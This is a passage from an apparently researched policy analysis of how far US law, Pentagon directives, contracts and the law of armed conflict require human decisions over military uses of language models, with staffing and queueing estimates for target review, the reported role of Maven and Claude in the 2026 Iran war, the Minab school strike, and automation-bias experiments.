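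The clause restricts a model's use only where another rule requires human control. Directive 3000.09 is the obvious candidate, but it requires appropriate human judgment and, as Transformer pointed out within days, prohibits neither autonomous nor semi-autonomous weapons. If the Pentagon's senior officials approve a weapon that selects its own targets, the clause does not stop an OpenAI model from directing it unless some other rule requires human control of that weapon. OpenAI relies on its cloud-only term as a further barrier.

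The clause also hardly applies to advice. A model that ranks targets for an officer to approve does not direct weapons independently or take over the officer's decision, so the warehouse strike would comply.

The clause still has some value for OpenAI because it makes a breach of the Pentagon's human-control rules a breach of contract too, rather than only an internal matter for the Pentagon. OpenAI says it could then terminate the contract, though it would first have to find out about the breach.

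OpenAI also claims in its FAQ that the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons as they exist now, so the Pentagon's use of the models would have to meet those standards even if the government later changed them. The published wording only partly supports this claim. It gives a date for Directive 3000.09, 25 January 2023, but only in a separate sentence that requires rigorous verification, validation and testing of any AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems before deployment. The sentence on human control refers to law, regulation and policy without any date.

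OpenAI could argue that the present-tense "requires" refers to the rules at signing. The government could reply that the drafters knew how to specify a version, since they did so in the next sentence, and that permission to use the system for "all lawful purposes" would normally refer to the law at the time of use. On the published text, the government has the better argument, and an FAQ by one party is weak evidence of what both agreed to. But the full contract is not public, and a clause on definitions or on later changes in the law could settle the question either way.

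The order to update the directive came barely three months after the agreement, so the answer could soon matter. Even if OpenAI is right, the contract would preserve a 2023 directive that allows autonomous weapons. It would keep the old testing rules and any other rules the update weakened, but would not add a general requirement for a human decision.

On 2 March the parties added a firmer limit on another subject, a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans that explicitly covers deliberate tracking and the use of commercially acquired personal data. The ban still refers to applicable laws, but it also describes the forbidden conduct. OpenAI announced no similar addition on human control.

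### The law of armed conflict

The law of armed conflict binds US forces regardless of what a directive or contract allows. It contains three duties that are central to targeting:

- **Distinction.** Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones, and may direct attacks only at military targets.
- **Proportionality.** They must not launch an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
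- **Precaution.** They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, take feasible steps to reduce civilian harm, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that it would break the other two rules.

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out all three. The United States never ratified it but accepts the basic principles as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty. The protocol places the main duties of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Those planners and decision-makers are people, and a commander who follows a model's recommendation still has the same legal duty.

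Governments and lawyers disagree about whether the law requires a person to make each decision. The International Committee of the Red Cross argues that these judgments depend so much on context that people have to make them. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* also places the legal obligations on people, but does not treat a weapon as unlawful just because it is autonomous. In the Pentagon's view, a commander can meet the obligations in advance by choosing a suitable weapon and limiting where and when it operates.

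For a language model that only advises, the duty of precaution is probably the most important of the three. In the warehouse case, staff had hours before the strike, and the informant's note was in the headquarters' files. One analyst could have searched the sixty reports for any mention of civilians, and a lawyer could reasonably argue that the duty to verify required this search. The argument would be much weaker if the commander had had only ninety seconds to decide.

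The commander might still have a defence. The legal test is what information was reasonably available at the time, and this commander asked about civilians and had no obvious reason to distrust the answer. It is debatable whether a note counts as "available" if it was in the files but not in the summary. The defence would be weaker if the headquarters knew its model tended to omit such details than if it had no way of knowing.

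### Nuclear weapons and the defence bill

Nuclear use is the clearest case of a decision US policy reserves for a person. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy, promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use. Because it includes "informing", the promise could cover analysis and early warning as well as the launch itself. The defence act for fiscal year 2025 states as US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions when carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. The October 2024 framework had turned the 2022 promise into a prohibition for agencies, but it was part of the guidance associated with the memorandum that Trump rescinded.

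The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027, finished on 10 June 2026, would prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting too. The ban would be firmer than the 2022 policy because it would be law, but narrower because a model could still help prepare the information and target lists on which the president relies.

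For other weapons, the bill would write the directive's review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer abolish it on its own. It would also ban the use of AI to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). This goes further than the directive, which uses the same phrase but requires only that a system's design allow for such judgment. The committee elaborates on the phrase by requiring that operators be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control.

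The Pentagon would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a central register of failures and near misses. If these duties cover targeting software, investigators could learn after a bad strike which reports a model had received and what it had left out. But the office responsible for testing the systems may struggle, because the Pentagon's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds.

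Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026) reports that the bill calls for security standards for AI agents and for the department to use agents "at scale and speed". Such standards can make an agent harder to hijack, but they can do so without requiring a person to approve its actions. Congress had not passed the final bill by early December 2026, and it is unclear how much of the committee's text will survive.

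### International commitments

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and more than fifty states have since endorsed it. It is not legally binding, but it covers more than Directive 3000.09 because its definition of military AI includes decision-support systems. Endorsing states commit to training the people who use or approve such systems to understand the systems' limits and reduce the risk of automation bias, and to providing senior oversight of high-consequence uses. The declaration does not list decisions that a person must make. Its first version called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the final text of November 2023 left this out.

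Other governments use different words for the human role. The Cove reports that British military policy requires "appropriate human oversight" and that NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care", almost the same phrase as in the Pentagon's 2020 principle. In September 2025, 42 states, not including Australia, called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement to the UN expert group on autonomous weapons.

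On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), but governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. If the experts define a weapon as narrowly as Directive 3000.09 does, software that only recommends targets will fall outside the new rules as well.

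### Which uses require a human decision?

The Pentagon has had separate guidance for software development since 8 September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). It is unclear whether this guidance requires a person to approve each change. The table summarises the US rules for each kind of use. Unit orders and classified policies may require further approvals.

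| Use | Main rule | Must a person decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Office drafting | 2020 AI ethical principles | No specific approval, but personnel remain responsible |
| Intelligence summaries | 2020 AI ethical principles | No specific approval; NSPM-11 appears to have ended the 2024 duty to warn readers |
| Software development | Pentagon guidance of September 2026 | Unclear |
| Administrative agents | 2020 AI ethical principles | No specific approval; the Senate bill would add security standards |
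| Target recommendations | Law of armed conflict; Directive 3000.09 only if the software counts as part of a weapon system | Not for the recommendation, but people who plan or decide on the attack must take feasible steps to verify the target |
| Semi-autonomous weapons | Directive 3000.09; law of armed conflict | Yes, an operator selects the target or specific group of targets |
| Autonomous weapons | Directive 3000.09; law of armed conflict | Not for each target; senior officials approve the weapon unless an exemption or waiver applies |
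| Cyber operations | Law of armed conflict, where it applies; Directive 3000.09 excludes them | No specific approval under the directive |
| Nuclear launch | 2022 Nuclear Posture Review; defence act for fiscal year 2025 | Yes, as a matter of policy; the Senate bill would ban AI from the decision by law |

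## How much model output can people review?

A language model can summarise sixty reports in under a minute, but a person who wants to check the summary still has to read the reports. As models produce more, either more people have to review the outputs or reviewers have to spend less time on each one. Reviewers in a targeting headquarters can quickly run out of time, though the 2026 war in Iran suggests that they can lack other things too.

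### Counting the hours

The time needed for review follows from a short formula:

Person-hours = outputs × minutes per review × reviewers per output ÷ 60

Suppose that software proposes 1,000 targets a day and a headquarters requires two people to check each one for 30 minutes. The checks would take 1,000 × 30 × 2 ÷ 60 = 1,000 person-hours a day, but twenty staff on ten-hour shifts supply only 200. If they have to finish the list, each reviewer has six minutes per target, assuming no time is spent on meals, briefings or shift handovers.

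The headquarters could keep its 30-minute standard by adding eighty people or by reviewing only 200 targets a day. Dropping the second reviewer would give the first one twelve minutes instead of six. Six minutes is long enough to read a one-page summary and look at a photograph. In the warehouse case, where one informant's note among sixty reports mentioned displaced families, a reviewer with six minutes would have six seconds for each report.

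Reviewers also spend time on candidate targets they reject, so published strike counts understate the number of reviews. A headquarters that strikes 300 targets may have considered a thousand.

Review is easier to staff for office work, because the people who ask for drafts also read them. GenAI.mil's roughly half a million near-daily users are therefore all potential reviewers. Reviewers don't have enough time where a few people check output for everyone else, as in a targeting cell, or where agents work without anyone waiting for each result.

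### Why queues lengthen near full use

Reviewers need more hours than the formula requires, because work arrives unevenly and some reviews take longer than others. They cannot save an idle hour for the next morning, when forty targets might arrive at once. The busier reviewers are on average, the longer a backlog lasts, because they have less spare time to clear it.

Queueing theory has a standard formula for the simplest case, in which work arrives at random for a single reviewer and reviews vary in length. If reviews take up a share *u* of the reviewer's time, the average wait before a review starts is the average review time multiplied by *u* ÷ (1 − *u*). Raising *u* from 80% to 90% adds an eighth to the workload but more than doubles the wait. A team with a shared queue has much shorter waits because any free member can take the next item, but its waits also rise steeply near full use.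 The table gives long-run averages for 30-minute reviews.

| Share of staff time in use | Average wait, one reviewer | Average wait, team of twenty |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 hours | 2 minutes |
| 90% | 4.5 hours | 8 minutes |
| 95% | 9.5 hours | 23 minutes |
| 99% | 49.5 hours | 2 hours 20 minutes |

Above 100% there is no stable average, and the backlog grows as long as work keeps coming. The twenty reviewers in the illustration would review 200 targets to the full standard on the first day and leave 800 for the second, when another 1,000 would arrive.

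The table probably understates the problem for a headquarters at war, since wars tend to begin with a burst of work. A report to Congress can wait until somebody has read it, but an aircraft's departure time is hard to move, so commanders under pressure are more likely to shorten or skip some reviews than to accept a delay.

### Checking a sample

A unit that cannot check every output can check a random sample. If a fraction *p* of outputs is wrong, the chance that a sample of *n* contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 1% of outputs wrong, the chance is 63% for a sample of 100 and 95% for a sample of 300. The chance of finding an error is probably lower, because checkers are unlikely to recognise every error they see.

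Sampling estimates the error rate but leaves errors outside the sample uncorrected. Suppose a headquarters produces 10,000 summaries a month and 100 of them are wrong. A sample of 300 will contain about three of the wrong ones, and correcting those leaves about 97 in circulation. The estimate is also rough, because three errors in a sample of 300 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 3%.

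Rare errors are much harder to find this way. If one summary in a thousand omits something as important as the families in the warehouse, a sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including such a summary. The headquarters would need to check about 3,000 summaries to raise that chance to 95%.

A logistics office can review a sample of a model's output to judge whether the model is good enough for travel forms, or whether a new version is worse than the old one, and it can correct most mistakes in the forms later. In targeting, however, a 1% error rate means ten wrong targets in every thousand, and a commander who knows only the rate cannot identify them.

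### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known evidence that software can reduce the staff needed for targeting comes from exercises held before Maven was known for its language models. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers practised finding, identifying and prioritising targets and assigning them to firing units. They began with simulations and progressed to firing live rounds at practice targets.

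According to Probasco, the corps showed that it could match the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which many regard as the most efficient in US military history. The corps's cell had roughly 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the Iraq cell.

It is unclear what "match" means here. Probasco gives no performance figures with the comparison, such as targets per hour, errors or minutes of review. Her team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one exercise. She notes that General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project, judged the developers by the efficiency of targeting. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a small cell could move targets through the process quickly, but much weaker evidence of how well the cell checked them, especially because a firing range has no residents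 to check for.

*What is Human in Judgment?*, by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), repeats the comparison and adds that units using Maven cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. The ratio of about 100 in Probasco's passage compares numbers of staff, and she gives no figure for time there.

Most of the saving Probasco describes comes from using software to handle information. Without Maven, she writes, staff had to collect and process data, seek permission and match munitions to targets by hand. Maven highlighted images for analysts and passed their requests digitally to the people choosing targets and then to the firing units. Her description mentions computer vision and workflow software but no language model. Software can remove such clerical work without anyone reviewing less. But people who handle data by hand also see it, and some of the 2,000 may have caught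 mistakes they weren't formally responsible for finding.

People in a small cell can also notice patterns. Soldiers told Probasco's team that an algorithm's performance had dropped when the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it. Much like sampling, this oversight depends on seeing many outputs over time, and it works best for faults that repeat.

Army leaders hoped to make 1,000 high-quality decisions in an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as to choose one. Probasco does not say how many people would make them. If twenty people divided the decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

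### The pace of the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Adm. Brad Cooper, who runs American operations in the region as commander of US Central Command, later told Congress that US forces flew more than 10,200 sorties and carried out over 13,500 strikes in 38 days of major combat during Operation Epic Fury (*Statement from Adm. Brad Cooper Before the House Committee on Armed Services*, 2026). Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, as saying that the operation used Maven to conduct strike missions against "13,000 targets in 38 days". Strikes and targets are different units, since forces may hit one target several times, but the two totals are close.

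CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports more than 1,000 targets in the opening 24 hours, which it calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. After three weeks, the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures that Al-Monitor (2026) reported.

The number of strikes alone doesn't show that careful review was impossible. According to the official total, US forces carried out about 355 strikes a day. If each strike had one target and each target received two 30-minute reviews, the work would have taken 355 person-hours a day, or 36 people on ten-hour shifts. A command responsible for a whole region could surely find that many. Reviewing all the first day's targets that same day would have taken about 100 people, but reviewers could have done much of the work earlier, because the military prepares lists of fixed targets years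 in advance.

*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites a book on Project Maven for the claim that the programme has since raised the pace of targeting to 5,000 targets in a single day. At that pace, the same standard of review would need 500 people a day.

The Pentagon told Breaking Defense that Maven's peak daily use of tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write, rose by 4,425% during the operation. At one point it reached about 20 billion tokens a day. Much of this was probably text going into the models, such as documents to summarise, and some of it may not have concerned Iran. But even if only 1% was output for people to read, that would be about 150 million words a day, which would take a thousand people about ten hours to read at a normal speed. People therefore read at most a small fraction of Maven's traffic, possibly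 because most of it was never shown to them.

### What Claude did within Maven

Accounts differ on what the language model did in the campaign. Kane and Chaudhry, citing The Washington Post, write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that Claude's role was to scan and summarise relevant documents, while Maven suggested and ranked targets.

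The figure of 1,000 is somewhat doubtful because US forces struck roughly that many targets on the first day. If Claude had generated the list and people had reviewed it, they would have rejected almost none of the targets. It seems more likely that successive reports turned a count of targets struck with Maven's help into a count of targets generated by Claude. The distinction between creating targets and identifying points of interest is not very reassuring, because a model that identifies points of interest determines which places an intelligence officer looks at first, and the officer may soon nominate those places as targets.

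A few days into the war, Emelia Probasco, whose study is the source of the staffing comparison, said on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* (2026) that Maven does many things that don't involve Claude, such as moving data around. She said she did not know exactly what Central Command was doing, but she expected AI to help mainly with the volume of data and thought it was very good at writing the daily report to the command centre. Another guest, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, thought planners needed an AI tool to work through Maven's many menus at a useful speed.

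The Pentagon has said more on the record about what Maven can do than about what it did. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that Maven can search large collections of intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action, but declined to give specific examples from Iran. The Pentagon and Palantir also declined to comment to Al-Monitor on how Maven had performed. It is reasonable to conclude that Claude processed documents for the campaign. It is not publicly established whether Claude ranked targets or, if it did, how often anyone acted on the rankings.

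### What officials say about human decisions

Cooper said in a March video reported by DefenseScoop, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". In April he also told a Pentagon briefing that humans were "always in the loop", according to IANS's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*.

There is no public evidence that any weapon in the campaign chose its own target on a language model's advice, and Cooper's statements may well be accurate. But he did not give the quantities in the formula: how many people reviewed a target, how long they took and how many candidates they rejected. His description would fit both a process with two half-hour reviews and one with a single click.

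Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, says in O'Connor (2026), *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to check the intelligence and that mistakes will follow. Albergotti reports a similar worry, that reviewers will fall behind or give in to pressure to approve targets they have not had time to vet. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* warns of trading human consideration for speed. These judgements are plausible, but none includes a measured review time.

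### The school strike in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the dead at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media have given a total of 182. The school, which had its own website, stood beside a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside its perimeter. A wall had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images that Air Force Times cites.

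There is little official information about the strike. The Pentagon announced an investigation in March and assigned it to a general from outside Central Command. Cohen reported for CNN in July, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that members of Congress say the general submitted a first version in April. President Trump has said it is "possible" that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces led to the strike, but he doubts that any report can be conclusive. Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026), which summarises reporting by Bloomberg. O'Connor reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November.

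Nearly everything else about the cause comes from people who spoke anonymously or from leaks. They agree that the information about the site was out of date:

- In March, two sources told Reuters (2026) that the officials who prepared the targets appeared to have used old intelligence.
- Also in March, US officials told The New York Times that the inquiry was looking at AI and other technical systems as possible causes, but that ordinary human error was more likely.
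- Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed analysts who had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school. The site probably came from a target list that the military had built up over decades.
- In July, three sources told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. The warnings were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Two of the sources said the reason was "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.
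- The Los Angeles Times reported that investigators had found a missed note from an intelligence analyst, who had noticed changes at the site years earlier, and systems that did not share data, according to The Decoder.

None of these accounts describes a language model inventing the target or misreading a document about it. O'Connor also mentions reports of over-reliance on AI, so the sources do not entirely agree. They may also have their own interests, since blaming an old database protects the AI programme, while blaming the software would protect the commanders. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether it had used Maven to identify the school as a target. Even if it had, that would not establish that AI caused the error, because Maven could have passed along or ranked an old entry that people had created. The unreleased report is the most likely place to find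 an answer.

If the anonymous accounts are right, the strike shows a limit of the review formula, which is that more minutes help only if reviewers use them to check information that could contradict the target file. Albergotti writes that reviewers would normally have looked over the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. But a reviewer with an outdated file, and no comparison between old and new images, would have had little reason to doubt it. Thirty minutes with that file might have been no better than six, while a web search for the school would have taken perhaps one minute.

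Time pressure probably did affect how staff handled the warnings. Each warning that intelligence is old creates more work, because somebody has to find and check recent images. When a thousand targets are due on one day and many of the files are years old, there can be too few staff to do that work, and bypassing the warnings is the quickest way to finish. This is an inference from what CNN's sources said about expediency. A strong objection is that the military had years before the war to refresh the list. A US official told CNN that the failures went back years and had several layers, so adding reviewers on 27 February might have helped less than adding a few in 2024.

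The Yeshiva World reports that Central Command, the Pentagon and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. Central Command has also tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases by itself, so a person has to act on each flag. The changes make stale entries easier to find but add to the reviewers' work, and another commander in a hurry could presumably still override the results.

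### Can faster processing free time for checking?

Supporters of these systems reply that speed can improve review. If software collects reports, matches weapons and fills in forms, staff can spend their time on judgement. Breaking Defense reported that Stanley told a technology conference he wanted "the best human-machine team possible", in which machines process data quickly and people add context and legal judgement. Albergotti argues that closer computer analysis of satellite images could have prevented the Minab strike.

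The reply is right in principle, but it depends on what a headquarters does with the time it saves. In an invented example, twenty staff with 200 working hours a day between them can handle 40 targets a day if each target needs four and a half hours of preparation and half an hour of checking. New software then cuts the preparation to half an hour. If the headquarters stays at 40 targets a day, it can spend four and a half hours checking each one. If it raises the number to 200, each target gets the same half-hour check as before, and at 350 the checking time falls to about four minutes.

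In Iran, much of the gain seems to have gone into more strikes. CSIS presents the tenfold increase on the first day as an achievement of Maven, and Kane and Chaudhry write that the pace was more than double that at the start of the 2003 Iraq war. Feldstein told O'Connor that militaries use targeting systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. A headquarters that added reviewers as it added targets could still have maintained its standard of checking.

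The known staffing changes suggest that capacity for review fell. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Pentagon dissolved its programme for reducing civilian harm in 2025, months before the war. The programme had called for real-time mapping of where civilians were and deeper analysis of risks before an attack. Central Command's civilian harm team shrank from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026), published in July. Such a team does not review every target, but if it did, at 355 strikes a day, ten people on ten-hour shifts could give each strike about 17 minutes, and one person could give it less than two. Other staff, such as military lawyers and intelligence analysts, also check targets, but there are no public figures on whether they gained time to do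 so.

Better evidence would come from records of the targeting process. The most direct measure is how many minutes reviewers spend on each target, especially on original reports and recent images, before and after a unit adopts the software. If that figure rises while the number of targets stays the same, the software has freed time for checking. Other useful measures would be the share of candidates that reviewers reject or send back, the age of the intelligence at approval, and the number of warnings that commanders override. Maven carries requests through the chain of command, so it may already hold much of this data.

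Even adequate review times would not prove that the checks worked. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that only copies existing tasks can speed up such errors. Assessments after strikes would show whether wrong targets became rarer as the software spread.

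The military finished the first two stages of its standard damage assessment of the Minab strike within a week. It had not begun the third by early July, according to CNN's sources. In that stage, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. The sources called the omission unprecedented for such a noteworthy strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage. But the sources said Central Command has restricted what investigators learned from their interviews to a handful of officers, even though commanders who were still ordering strikes could have used it to avoid repeating the mistake.

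## Do reviewers catch the model's mistakes?

Reviewers with plenty of time can still approve a wrong answer. In recent experiments, the share of a machine's wrong answers that people followed ranged from one in twelve, among future US Army officers identifying aircraft, to more than four in five, among members of the public reading a language model's explanations. No public experiment seems to have tested military staff checking a model's summaries or target recommendations, so most of the evidence comes from other tasks, many of them medical.

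### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People make an error of commission when they act on wrong advice, for example by trusting software that has wrongly marked a building as a barracks. They make an error of omission when they fail to act because the system did not alert them. The warehouse case was an error of omission, since the summary did not mention the displaced families and nobody looked for them.

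Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the tendency to reject automated advice even when it is right. Both tendencies have contributed to deaths. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification helped cause two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, partly blame an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

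A headquarters therefore cannot solve the problem by telling staff to be more suspicious of the model. Suspicious staff would probably catch more of its errors, but they would also reject more good advice, including warnings that a target is civilian.

### The aircraft test

Horowitz and Kahn tested both tendencies in a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, published in a journal in 2024. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wing and the shape of the wing tip and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten rounds in which each aircraft was partly hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify it.

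In most rounds, after participants answered, they received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The survey described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The recommendation was right or wrong at random, and participants could then change their answer. In the remaining rounds, they received no advice and could not change their answer.

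The estimated probability that people changed their answer after AI advice was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Changing an answer was not always a mistake, because the advice was often right.

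### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course in international relations, and 236 completed the test for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

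The main analysis covers only AI advice in the five easier rounds. In the harder rounds, one of the three identifying features was completely hidden, so participants could not check the advice by eye.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| All trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not change to a right answer on the AI's advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
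| Adjusted chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all these trials, including the half or so in which the AI was right and there was no wrong advice to follow. The 8.3% and 18.2% are a better guide to what happens when a model makes a mistake, because they cover only trials with wrong advice. They also adjust for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. The margins of error are fairly wide, from 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and from 15.0% to 21.3% for the public.

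Kahn and colleagues call the third row algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which is almost certainly too high. They count advice as followed only if the person changed their answer to match it, so a cadet who correctly answered "enemy" and then heard the AI agree appears to count as rejecting the AI. The number of trials supports this reading. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, with AI advice in 44% of rounds, which would produce about 519 trials. The analysis has 516, so the researchers cannot have removed the many trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. They do acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

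Cadets were much less likely than the public to abandon a right answer because of wrong advice, but it is unclear why. The paper suggests that military education and familiarity with AI help, but says it cannot prove this. In its statistical model, neither knowledge of AI nor attitudes to it predicted who would follow wrong advice. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right. The public got 52%, which is about what guessing would achieve with two possible answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. But practice scores did not predict errors in the statistical model either, so skill may not be the full explanation.

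The cadets sensibly put more trust in the adviser when it was described as extensively tested. They changed their answers almost twice as often as when it was described as still in testing. The description made practically no difference to the young members of the public.

### What the rates mean for 10,000 recommendations

The number of wrong recommendations that reviewers accept depends on how often the system is wrong and how often they follow it when it is:

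Accepted errors = recommendations × share wrong × share of wrong ones followed

If a system makes 10,000 recommendations and 2% are wrong, reviewers have 200 errors to catch. Reviewers like the cadets would accept about 17 of them (200 × 8.3%), and reviewers like the public sample would accept about 36. Using the 3.9% and 9.0% by mistake would give 8 and 18, about half as many.

Even 17 is probably too low for the cadets, because it leaves out cases in which the reviewer would have made the same mistake without the AI. If cadets identified aircraft as well in the timed rounds as in practice, they would get 23% wrong by themselves. They would therefore already agree with the error in 46 of 200 wrong recommendations. Adding the 17 cases in which a cadet switches from a right answer to the AI's wrong one gives about 63 uncaught errors. This is a rough estimate, and time pressure could make the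 true number higher.

The adviser in the experiment was also wrong about half the time, making it much less reliable than a system a headquarters would choose to buy. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A reviewer whose software is right 98% of the time sees an average of 49 good recommendations for each bad one, and may have stopped looking closely before the bad one appears. A more accurate model makes fewer errors, but reviewers may catch a smaller share of them.

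### Why the result may not apply to language models

Cadets had to commit to an answer before they received the AI's input. But analysts often ask a model for a summary because they have not read the reports, so they have no answer of their own to compare it with.

A study of mammograms suggests that experts can do much worse than the cadets. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. The ten correct suggestions at the start may explain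 part of the difference from the West Point results, but the two tasks differ in too many ways for us to be sure.

Aircraft identification is also much easier to check than a summary of many reports. People are more likely to defer to a system when its output is harder to verify independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. The review also describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals whose diagnoses were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no advice.

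The test could only measure errors of commission. Every recommendation named the aircraft as friendly or enemy, and the cadets had no chance to correct themselves when the adviser gave no recommendation. The test therefore doesn't show how many of them would have noticed that a summary left something out, and such omissions are arguably the greater danger with language models.

The public also took the test three years before the cadets, in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. By the time the cadets took it, they had been exposed to such tools for years. Kahn and colleagues argue that identifying aircraft does not depend on knowing the technology and that the average person's knowledge has changed little. Their argument is reasonable for the task itself but less convincing for trust in AI, which heavy use of chatbots could have raised or lowered. Cadets also lack the experience of staff officers,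 and a mistake in a 12-minute survey endangers no one. Kahn and colleagues recommend testing non-commissioned officers, members of other services and officers later in their careers.

### Why errors in text are hard to notice

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, distinguish between suspecting an answer, checking it and relying on it. An analyst may suspect a sentence but have no time to look it up, or may open the right report but miss the contradiction. Nearly all of the 18 studies they list measured whether people relied on the answer, but few measured whether people suspected it. When a study measures only reliance, a high error rate does not show whether readers never doubted the text or doubted it but failed to find the problem.

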